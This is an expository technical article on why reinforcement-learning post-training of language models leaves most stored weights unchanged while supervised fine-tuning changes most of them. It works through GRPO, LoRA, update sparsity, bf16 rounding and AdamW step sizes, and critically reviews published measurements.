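# How few parameters reinforcement learning changes in a language model, compared with supervised fine-tuning

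## The two training methods and four meanings of a small change

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are the two main ways to train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example answers supplied in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers who compared models before and after training found that reinforcement learning often leaves most of the stored numbers exactly as they were, while SFT on outside examples usually changes most of them. Others found that reinforcement learning still works when it can adjust only a few of these numbers. Researchers disagree about what causes this difference between the methods, because the two tend to differ in several ways at once: the kind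 of feedback, the origin of the answers, the size of the training steps and sometimes the number format.

A model's weights are its stored numbers, arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. The model computes by multiplying lists of numbers by these matrices, layer after layer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 7,615,487,488 weights, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again.

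Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (pretraining). All later training is called post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three types: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, an automatic check scores the model's own answers, for example by comparing them with the known result of a maths problem.

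### What each method rewards

Write $x$ for a question, $y$ for an answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$ after the question and the earlier tokens. SFT minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

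The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over the example answers. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so less likely tokens add more. The formula treats tokens that carry the solution the same way as tokens that reflect the writer's habits. If the example opens with "Let us first observe that", the loss falls when the model learns to open that way too.

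Reinforcement learning starts from a different quantity, the average reward $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$, where $R(y)$ is the score of answer $y$. To raise it, the training program needs the gradient, the direction in weight space along which $J$ climbs fastest. The checker that produces $R$ is an ordinary program and has no gradient, but it needs none, since only the probabilities depend on the weights. The derivation in Lambert uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$ to turn the sum over all possible answers into an average over answers the model actually samples:

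$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

This is the policy gradient ("policy" means the model seen as a rule for choosing the next token). Morris and colleagues write both methods in the same notation, which shows that the formulas differ in two places. In the policy gradient, the answers $y$ come from the model instead of a data set, and each answer's term is multiplied by its reward $R(y)$. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers contribute nothing to the update, and correct answers contribute exactly what they would in SFT.

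### One GRPO step on one question

Most of the reinforcement learning discussed here uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-weight model for mathematics, introduced GRPO and used a trained reward model to score answers. RLVR replaces the reward model with the automatic check and keeps the rest of the procedure the same.

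Suppose the question is: a baker sells 14 loaves at £3 and 6 rolls at £1; how much does she take? The current model samples eight answers, each with its own working. The checker looks at the final number, finds 48 in two of them, and hands out two ones and six zeros. GRPO then computes for each answer $i$ an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

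where $r_i$ is the reward and $G$ the number of answers. The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, which gives the two correct answers an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. A clumsy detour on the way to 48 goes up along with the rest, and five sound lines before a final slip go down.

The update then raises the objective

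$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of the answer, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. At the first update on a fresh batch, this ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. On later updates with the same answers, clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once its ratio has left the allowed band in the intended direction. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, while Morris and colleagues used 0.001 on one maths data set and no penalty on another. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per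 question and made one update per batch, at a learning rate (the multiplier that sets the size of each step) of one millionth.

When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. According to *RePO* (2025), this happens especially on questions that are far too easy or far too hard. The paper proposes reusing older answers to get around the problem.

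Negative advantages make GRPO less different from SFT than they seem to. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the model's own samples is zero. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, length averaging and clipping, the expected update points in the same direction as SFT on freshly sampled correct answers. Single updates from eight samples can still differ a lot, and real training consists of such updates. But the claim that learning from wrong answers keeps most weights unchanged would need further explanation.

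### Whose answers the model learns from

On-policy data are answers sampled from the current model during training. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as a human writer, a stronger model, or an earlier version of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organizes its survey of the field around this distinction. It separates this from the older distinction between offline and online learning, which concerns whether the training set is fixed or keeps growing.

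The source of the training answers matters because each token depends on the ones before it. SFT on a textbook solution trains the model to continue the textbook's sentences, but in use the model continues its own, including mistakes that may never have appeared in off-policy training. However, outside answers can introduce a method that the model would almost never find by itself. On-policy training has trouble doing this because it can only reinforce what appears in the model's own samples.

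Several methods mix features of SFT and GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* describes most of them with one formula, in which a data source supplies the answers and a coefficient multiplies each token's gradient. The table follows that scheme and adds on-policy distillation.

| Method | Where the answers come from | Coefficient on each token |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Outside examples, fixed in advance | Always 1 |
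| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model before this training began | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
| Online rejection sampling | The current model | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
| DPO | Fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer | Positive for the preferred answer, negative for the rejected one |
| GRPO | The current model | The advantage, above or below zero |
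| On-policy distillation | The current model (the student) | Set token by token from a teacher model |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is SFT on the model's own answers, with the wrong ones removed. It keeps the SFT loss but changes the source of the answers, which makes it the natural control for testing whether the loss or the data causes an effect. The answers start out on-policy but become less so as training changes the weights. In *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison, resampling from the current model made little difference early in training but a clear difference later.

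Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without sampling new ones. Its coefficient is largest where the model favours the rejected answer over the preferred one more than it did at the start of training. Lambert correctly counts DPO as off-policy by default, but the label covers very different cases. Pairs that the model wrote before training began are close to what it would write now, while pairs from another model may not be.

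In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the answers and a stronger teacher model gives feedback on every token, which Zhao and colleagues discuss as teacher-guided transfer on the learner's own output. The student learns from its own answers, as in GRPO, but the feedback is as detailed as in SFT. If this method also changes few weights, a sparse reward cannot be the whole reason GRPO changes few.

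Even GRPO is rarely strictly on-policy. According to Lambert, it commonly takes one to four gradient steps per batch of answers, and after the first step the answers come from a slightly older version of the model. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) lists other causes: reusing stored answers, and sampling and training on machines that are out of step with each other. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) treats some mismatch as unavoidable, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. The usual remedy is to reweight each answer by the ratio of the two probabilities. "On-policy" is therefore a matter of degree, but GRPO's slightly outdated samples are still much closer to on-policy than solutions written by someone else.

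### Four ways for a change to be small

"Reinforcement learning barely changes the model" can mean four things, and people often switch between them without noticing. Let $W$ be a weight matrix before training, $W'$ the same matrix afterwards, and $\Delta W = W' - W$ the change.

*Few weights change.* Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is the same before and after training. If 30 of 100 weights differ, the sparsity is 70 per cent, regardless of how much those 30 changed.

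*The change has low rank.* The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, each row that is a linear combination of the other remaining rows. A $d \times k$ matrix has rank at most the smaller of $d$ and $k$.

*Few trainable numbers suffice.* The experimenter sets up the training so that it can adjust only a few numbers, and the model still learns the task.

*The outputs move little.* Here the standard measure is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities before and after,

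$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $p$ favours things that $q$ thought unlikely. It is not symmetric: swapping $p$ and $q$ usually gives another value. It also depends on the questions used to measure it, so a model can stay put on maths problems and shift on legal ones.

Two changes to a 4-by-4 matrix are enough to pull the four apart:

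$$D = c\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad E = c\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal change $D$ alters 4 of the 16 entries, a sparsity of 75 per cent, and has rank 4, the highest possible, because no row is a combination of the others. The change $E$ alters every entry but has rank 1, the lowest possible for a nonzero change, because its rows are identical. A change that alters fewer entries can therefore have a higher rank.

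The number of trainable parameters depends on what the experimenter allows to vary during training, so the finished matrix alone doesn't determine it. If the experimenter fixes the pattern beforehand and trains only $c$, each matrix has one trainable number. If the four diagonal entries of $D$ can vary separately, $D$ has four.

Neither the number of weights that change nor the size of their changes determines how much the outputs change. Suppose the matrix is the last one in a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens. It turns a list $h$ of four internal values into four scores, and the model exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. Adding $E$ changes all sixteen weights but raises all four scores by the same amount, which cancels in the division. The probabilities therefore stay the same and the KL divergence is zero, for every input and however large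 $c$ is. Adding $D$ with $c = 1$ to a matrix that had scored the four tokens equally changes only four weights, but for $h = (1,0,0,0)$ it raises the first token's probability from 25 to about 48 per cent, a KL divergence of about 0.12.

Sparsity also depends on rounding, because it compares weights as they are stored. Many training runs store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with roughly the range of the 32-bit format fp32 but only two to three significant decimal digits. If the training program computes a change too small to reach the next number that bf16 can hold, the weight can finish training with its old stored value.

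### LoRA, and what was known before

One of the four properties does buy another: a matrix of low rank can be written with few numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, is built on that fact. It freezes the original matrix and trains a small addition,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The product $BA$ has the shape of $W$ and a rank of at most $r$. Training begins with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the addition is zero at first and the model behaves as before. Full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change, trains $d \times k$ numbers for this matrix; LoRA trains $r(d + k)$.

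GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a width of 12,288. A square matrix of that width has 150,994,944 weights. A rank-1 LoRA trains 24,576 numbers instead, about 6,000 times fewer, and a rank-4 LoRA trains 98,304.

After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W$ and store the sum. Ignoring rounding, this changes practically every entry of $W$, even though the update has low rank and LoRA trains few parameters. So the finding that reinforcement learning works with a tiny LoRA does not imply that full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged, nor does the second finding imply the first.

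LoRA also has a minimum size, since each adapted matrix needs at least one column in $B$ and one row in $A$. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, Morris and colleagues cite a minimum of about 3 million trainable parameters. Their variant, TinyLoRA, fixes the directions of the change in advance and trains only a small set of coefficients that mix them. Different matrices can share these coefficients, so a single coefficient can serve the whole model.

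The idea that fine-tuning needs few free numbers predates this work on reinforcement learning. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) used a 2018 measure called intrinsic dimension. They trained only $d$ numbers, which a fixed random projection spread over all the model's weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90 per cent of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, it was about 200 on a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers. The 90 per cent bar is lenient (if full fine-tuning reaches 85 per cent accuracy, 76.5 per cent is enough), but 200 is still strikingly few for a model of this size. Because the projection moves weights throughout the model, these changes are again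 small in how many numbers are trained but large in how many weights move.

Inspired by that result, Hu and colleagues reported that a rank of one or two could suffice for GPT-3. Both papers used labelled examples and no reinforcement learning, so supervised training can also work with few trainable parameters. The later claim therefore has to be that reinforcement learning needs far fewer than SFT on the same task with the same model. The sentence-pair task also gave the model a single yes or no per example, which is closer in amount of information to a right-or-wrong reward than to a page of worked solution. The early results don't show whether the number of parameters needed depends on the training method or on how much the model has to absorb from each example.

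## Released models compared before and after training

Many developers publish a model at several stages of its training. Anyone can subtract the weights of one version from those of the next and count the zeros to find how many weights stayed the same. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, using open models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The developers had used full fine-tuning in every case.

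The formula for update sparsity is

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1-\theta^0\|_0}{n},$$

where $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, $n$ is the number of weights, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero.

In practice the count is slightly looser than the formula, because it treats two weights as equal if they differ by at most 0.00001. This is a default tolerance in PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. It affects only small weights, because the models store their weights in bf16, where the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so any stored change exceeds the tolerance. Near 0.001 the gap is about 0.000008, so a weight can move to the next number and still count as unchanged.

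### How many weights stayed the same

The table lists the ten models in the main comparison. For models that also appear in the paper's appendix, the last column gives the count at a tolerance a thousand times stricter.

| Model | Method | Sampled new answers during training? | Unchanged (%), tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged (%), tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | No | 81.4 | 76.0 |
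| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | No | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | Yes | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Yes | 86.0 | – |
| Mistral 7B (beta version) | ORPO | No | 76.9 | 73.2 |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | No | 96.0 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | KTO | No | 81.2 | – |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | Yes | 80.8 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | No | 86.5 | 71.0 or 79.5 |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | Yes | 77.0 | 75.3 |

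PPO is the older policy-gradient method that GRPO simplifies. PRIME samples answers from the current model, as GRPO does, but also scores individual steps of an answer. KTO, ORPO and SimPO, like DPO, learn from a fixed set of answers already marked as better or worse.

Between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights in the released models stayed the same after training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for more than 8,000 steps, starting from a pretrained model with no SFT in between, but 86.0 per cent of R1-Zero's weights were unchanged at the end.

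Mukherjee and colleagues compared the SFT versions of Tulu 3 8B, Tulu 3 70B and Eurus-2 7B with the pretrained models they were built from. Only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights kept their values. The developers then trained the same models further with DPO or PRIME, which left 81.4, 95.2 and 77.0 per cent of the weights unchanged, respectively. Since both stages used the same model in each case, architecture can't explain the difference, but many other things could. Turning a raw text predictor into an assistant probably takes more change than refining an existing assistant, and developers choose the data, number of steps and learning rate separately for each stage. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not always have the exact training settings. They list learning rates for their own DPO and PRIME runs (0.0000005 in both) but none for the three SFT stages.

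The stricter count in the last column lowers some figures a lot. Eurus 7B falls from 96.0 to 71.8 per cent and the PPO model from 80.8 to 52.5, while DeepSeekMath hardly changes. The contrast with SFT remains, because a stricter tolerance can only lower the SFT figures too. The paper claims that at least 68.5 per cent of weights stay unchanged, but its appendix gives a sparsity of 53.2 per cent for the alpha version of the ORPO model, even at the looser tolerance. The main table also probably has the wrong label on its SimPO row. It gives 86.5 per cent, but the appendix gives 76.4 for that model and 86.5 for a related model with a different starting point. The last column gives a value for each of these two models.

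The paper's definition of reinforcement learning is also debatable, because it includes DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, which account for six of the ten rows. Of the other four models, DeepSeekMath and the PPO model learned from trained reward models, and PRIME combines an automatic check with a trained model that scores steps. That leaves DeepSeek-R1-Zero as the only model trained only with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

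In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), the same group (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues) later trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, using GRPO and AdamW, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights). At the same tolerance, 91 to 92 per cent of the weights stayed unchanged after training on mathematics or code. A 500-step run of the smaller model, on synthetic tasks that became harder as the model improved, left 86.7 per cent unchanged. The high shares of unchanged weights under reinforcement learning therefore also appear when the training settings are known, but the low shares for SFT still depend on released models with unknown settings.

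### Changes in every layer, at nearly full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weights changed by training were spread throughout the model, in both a DPO model and a PRIME model. Nearly every layer, and nearly every type of matrix within a layer, had about the same share of changed weights. The exception was layer normalisation, small sets of weights that rescale the values passing through the model, which hardly changed. If training changed only a fifth of the weights and these were all in a few layers, developers could freeze the rest of the model to save computation.

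They also computed the rank of each matrix of changes as a percentage of the highest possible rank. The average was 99.8 per cent for Tulu 3 8B (DPO), 99.5 for Eurus-2 7B (PRIME), 99.2 for Llama 3 8B (KTO) and 99.4 for DeepSeekMath 7B (GRPO). Like the diagonal matrix $D$, these matrices have few nonzero entries but high rank, so a low-rank LoRA could not reproduce them exactly.

The rank supports few further conclusions. A large matrix with random numbers scattered over a fifth of its entries and zeros elsewhere will almost certainly have close to full rank. Exact rank also counts every direction equally, whether it carries a millionth of the change or half of it. A low-rank adapter could therefore miss most of these directions and still capture whatever improved the answers.

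In their 2026 runs, Mukherjee and colleagues counted the directions needed to account for 99 per cent of the squared size of the change, which leaves out the faintest directions. With AdamW, the count was 85 to 90 per cent of the maximum in the Qwen3 models. The changes are spread over many directions by this measure too, but it measures the size of the changes in the weights, not their effect on the outputs.

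### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model twice to test whether training needed the weights it changed, which can't be determined by counting the unchanged ones. They first ran full fine-tuning and recorded which weights differed at the end in a mask, a list with a 1 for every changed weight and a 0 for every other. They then repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data, settings and number of steps, but multiplied each gradient by the mask before updating the weights. Only the weights that had changed in the first run could change in the second.

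The two resulting models agreed on 94.0 per cent of their weights with DPO and on 90.5 per cent with PRIME. With a tolerance of 0.0001 instead of 0.00001, they agreed on every weight. The masked models also scored at least as well as the unmasked ones. With DPO, the masked model averaged 41.9 per cent over five tests of logic, science and mathematics, compared with 40.3 for the unmasked model. With PRIME, the masked model scored 72.2 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 69.8 for the unmasked model. On the hardest level of MATH500, the scores were 45.5 and 40.3 per cent.

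Much of this agreement is automatic, because every weight outside the mask stays at its starting value in both models. If the DPO run left 81.4 per cent of the weights unchanged, as in the released Tulu model, the two runs could disagree on at most 18.6 per cent. They disagreed on 6.0 per cent, which would be about a third of the weights that training changed. For PRIME, the same estimate gives about two in five. Interpreting the perfect agreement at the looser tolerance would require knowing how many of the starting model's weights were already within 0.0001 of their trained values, which the paper does not report.

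The gains in score are probably noise. On MATH500, 2.4 points is 12 problems, and a score near 70 per cent on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. It is safe to conclude that the masked run did no worse, which is still interesting because it could not change most of the model's parameters.

The test can't establish that these particular weights are special. That would require training a random subset of the same size and finding that it does worse, and the experimenters report no such run. A random subset might do quite well, given what Aghajanyan and colleagues achieved with random projections. The mask also saves no computation by itself, since finding it takes a complete run of full fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest looking for ways to identify the weights early.

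### Overlap between runs

A special set of weights should at least turn up again when the training is repeated under different conditions. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues compared the sets of changed weights from pairs of runs. If run A changed the set $I_A$ and run B the set $I_B$, the overlap seen from A is

$$o_A = \frac{|I_A \cap I_B|}{|I_A|},$$

the share of A's changed weights that B changed too. If B had picked its weights at random, this share would equal the fraction of the whole model that B changed.

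| Difference between the runs | Changed by A (%) | Changed by B (%) | Share of A's changes also in B (by chance) | Share of B's changes also in A (by chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7 | 36.7 | 60.5 (36.7) | 60.6 (36.7) |
| Data: preference pairs (A), maths answers (B) | 36.7 | 14.6 | 26.7 (14.6) | 67.1 (36.7) |
| Seed, data and method: DPO (A), PRIME (B) | 12.9 | 23.0 | 59.1 (23.0) | 33.2 (12.9) |

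The overlap is 1.6 to 2.6 times the level expected by chance. It persists when the runs share neither data nor method, so something in the starting model must make certain weights more likely to change. But two runs that differed only in their random seed still differed in about 40 per cent of the weights they changed. It is therefore too strong to say that reinforcement learning trains a single, fixed subnetwork. Mukherjee and colleagues more carefully describe the subnetwork as partly transferable. Theshared part may also have nothing to do with reasoning or preferences, since bf16 can record smaller changes in small weights than in large ones.

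The new DPO runs in the first row used the Tulu preference data and started from the same SFT model as the released Tulu 3 8B. They left 63.3 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with 81.4 per cent for the released model, so sparsity differed by 18 points with the same method and starting model. Batch size may be the reason. The new runs used batches of 32, whereas the group's DPO run for the masking test used batches of 128, and smaller batches mean more updates for the same amount of data.

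### Familiar answers as the proposed cause

The KL penalty does little to explain why most weights stay the same in reinforcement learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, the sparsity was 69.8 per cent with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it. They conclude that gradient clipping, which limits the overall size of each update, also has almost no effect. An earlier SFT stage isn't necessary for sparsity either, since most of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights stayed the same without one.

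Mukherjee and colleagues favor the explanation that RL changes few parameters because it trains on answers to which the model already assigns high probability, which they call in-distribution data. On-policy answers are automatically in-distribution, and answers from other sources can be too if an earlier SFT stage trained the model on the same data. To separate this factor from the training method, they assembled cases in which SFT used in-distribution answers and DPO used out-of-distribution ones.

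| Method | Familiar answers: weights unchanged (%) | Unfamiliar answers: weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 91.2 (rejection-sampling fine-tuning); 69.4 (with repeated resampling) | 6.8 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| DPO | 81.4 (Tulu 3 8B) | 6.8 (Llama 3.1 8B); 7.7 (Zephyr 7B) |

In these results, the share of weights changed depends on how familiar the answers were to the model, not on the training method. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the ordinary SFT loss, with no negative advantages, yet it left 91.2 per cent of the weights unchanged. DPO changed more than 90 per cent of them when the pairs were unfamiliar. A right-or-wrong reward does select the answers for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but developers who write SFT examples also try to supply correct answers. The clearer difference is that the model itself writes the answers used in rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

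The formula for the SFT loss suggests why it could matter whether a model trains on its own answers. When the loss for one token is $-\log p$, its derivative with respect to the score that the model assigns to that token is $p - 1$. A token with a probability of 0.95 gives a derivative of −0.05, and one with a probability of 0.01 gives −0.99. A model's own answers consist mostly of tokens it considered likely, so most positions have only a weak effect on the weights. A textbook solution contains many more tokens that the model considered unlikely. This argument accounts only for small changes. Explaining how weights can keep exactly the same stored value also requires rounding, which the group added to its explanation in 2026.

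The best-matched comparison, which the paper doesn't highlight, is between rejection-sampling fine-tuning and the SFT stage of Eurus-2. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same loss, but sparsity was 91.2 per cent for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and at most 15 per cent for the Eurus-2 stage. The two trainings were not set up as a pair, and a higher learning rate or a much longer run in the Eurus-2 stage could account for part of the gap. Two of the DPO figures are also uncertain. The text gives 6.8 per cent for Zephyr where the table has 7.7, and the 6.8 for Llama with DPO is identical to the SFT figure in the row above it, which may be a copying error. Any of these values would count as a dense change, so the discrepancies don't affect the conclusion.

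A bigger problem is that Mukherjee and colleagues never measured familiarity. They inferred it from each model's training history, when they could have computed the average probability that the starting model gave to the training answers. And some of their results fit the explanation badly:

- Rejection sampling that repeatedly draws new answers from the current model is closer to on-policy than a single round of it, but its sparsity was lower (69.4 against 91.2 per cent).
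- In the main table, the four models that sampled new answers during training kept 78 per cent of their weights on average, and the six that didn't kept 86 per cent.
- The ORPO model started from the pretrained Mistral 7B with no separate SFT stage and learned from fixed answers, which ought to have been unfamiliar. It still kept 76.9 per cent of its weights.

None of these cases refutes the explanation, because the models differ in too many ways. But the cases suggest that strict on-policy sampling does not make updates sparser, and that training can leave most of a model's weights unchanged even when nobody has shown that the data is familiar to the model.

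Training length probably explains some of the mismatch. Mukherjee and colleagues followed a PRIME run through 21 saved versions and found that sparsity fell during training, then levelled off at around 80 per cent. About 7 per cent of the weights changed between one saved version and the next. Over the whole run, about 72 per cent never changed, 8 per cent changed but returned to their original values, and 20 per cent ended with new values. They argue that longer training would not eventually change most weights, citing DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for over 20 times as many steps and had a sparsity of 86.0 per cent. But R1-Zero is also a far larger model, and they note that sparsity tends to be higher in larger models within a family, so this comparison cannot show what 8,000 steps would do to a model with 7 billion weights.

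A comparison of optimisers in the 2026 paper also bears directly on the explanation. PPO trains two models on the same freshly sampled answers: the policy, which writes the answers, and a critic, which learns to predict how well they will score. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way with AdamW, about 12 per cent of the policy's weights changed, compared with about 61 per cent of the critic's. The critic has a different task and may have had a different learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference. Still, on-policy answers alone were not enough to keep most of the critic's weights unchanged.

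## How number format, step size and optimiser hide small updates

Large reinforcement learning runs often use some machines to train the model and others to generate its answers. After each update, the training machines must send the new weights to the others, about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights in bf16. To help reduce this traffic, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) counts how many weights change from one training step to the next.

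They trained five models with GRPO on competition maths problems: Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. Each run lasted 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003, and they repeated each one with four random seeds. At every step, about 99 per cent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 per cent kept exactly the same bf16 value from one step to the next. Even the steps that changed the most weights left over 98 per cent unchanged.

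In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same thing while working on the same traffic problem. In models with up to 72 billion weights, between 0.9 and 2.6 per cent of the bf16 values changed in a step. On Qwen3-8B, three reinforcement learning algorithms each changed about 1 per cent of the values.

### How a gradient can leave a weight unchanged

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients ($m$) and one of their squares ($v$). Leaving out some small corrections, it changes the weight by

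$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the gradient is the same at every step, the fraction is 1 or −1 and the weight moves by $\eta$, whether the gradient is large or small. If the gradient keeps switching sign, $m$ is close to zero and the weight hardly moves. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that no step in their runs could exceed ten times the learning rate. They expect typical steps to be about as large as the learning rate, although they did not measure this directly.

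The formula also weakens the argument that familiar answers change few weights because they produce small gradients. AdamW divides out the overall size of the gradients, so making all of them a hundred times smaller barely changes the steps. Familiar answers could still lead to small changes if their gradients often switch sign.

The number format then determines whether a step changes the stored weight. bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A step changes the stored weight only if it moves the weight past the midpoint between its current value and the next one. The distance to that midpoint is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky use the upper end as a rule of thumb, so an update must exceed roughly $|w|/256$.

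For a weight of 0.02, the rule gives a threshold of 0.02/256, or about 0.000078. At a learning rate of 0.000003, the weight needs about 26 full steps in the same direction before its bf16 value changes. (The exact bf16 spacing near 0.02 gives a threshold of 0.000061, or about 20 steps.) A weight of 0.0005 has a threshold of about 0.000002, so one step can change its bf16 value.

By the same rule, a single full step can change only weights smaller than about 0.00077. Miahi and Belilovsky measured the weights of five models from these families and found that 94.8 to 97.6 per cent were larger than that. In training, 99 per cent stayed the same. The researchers attribute the difference to gradients that switch sign and to small weights that are far from a midpoint.

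### From one step to a whole run

The 26 steps add up only if the training program stores the partial progress. Mixed-precision training, the usual arrangement, does this by keeping an fp32 copy of every weight, called the master weight. The program adds each update to this copy and rounds the result to bf16 for the model's computations. Without master weights, rounding cancels each small step immediately, so a weight of 0.02 would keep its value after 10,000 steps of 0.000003, even if they were all in the same direction.

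Miahi and Belilovsky report that their main runs used pure bf16. They also trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model with fp32 master weights. More than 99.4 per cent of its bf16 values still did not change at each step, because few master weights crossed a midpoint between adjacent bf16 values.

A training run can change many weights even if each step changes only a few. If every step changed a random 1 per cent of the weights, about 27 per cent would have changed at least once after 32 steps. Miahi and Belilovsky compared weights 32 steps apart and found that no more than about 3 per cent differed. The same weights must therefore have changed repeatedly, or many must have returned to earlier values. Training in pure bf16 makes repeated changes to the same weights likely, because only small weights can change.

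The 2026 runs by Mukherjee and colleagues, whose description of memory use includes fp32 master weights, better show what happens when small steps can add up. They trained Qwen3 models on maths for about 270 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. A weight that took a full step in the same direction every time would move 0.00027 in total. That is enough to change the bf16 value of any weight up to about 0.07, and at least 95 per cent of the weights in the models measured by Miahi and Belilovsky are smaller than 0.06. Yet about 91 per cent of the Qwen3 weights ended within the 0.00001 tolerance of their starting values.

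So rounding is only part of the explanation. Most weights must also have taken much smaller steps than the learning rate allows, or moved back and forth, leaving a net change small enough for rounding to erase.

### The learning rate as a confound

When Miahi and Belilovsky raised the learning rate in GRPO, fewer weights kept their values. The share of unchanged weights also fell at the start of each run, from nearly 100 per cent to about 98, as the learning rate rose from zero to 0.000003 over the first 20 steps. That share then recovered to between 99 and 99.5 per cent, although the learning rate stayed at its maximum. They attribute the recovery to AdamW's running averages, which need time to settle after the gradients begin to change.

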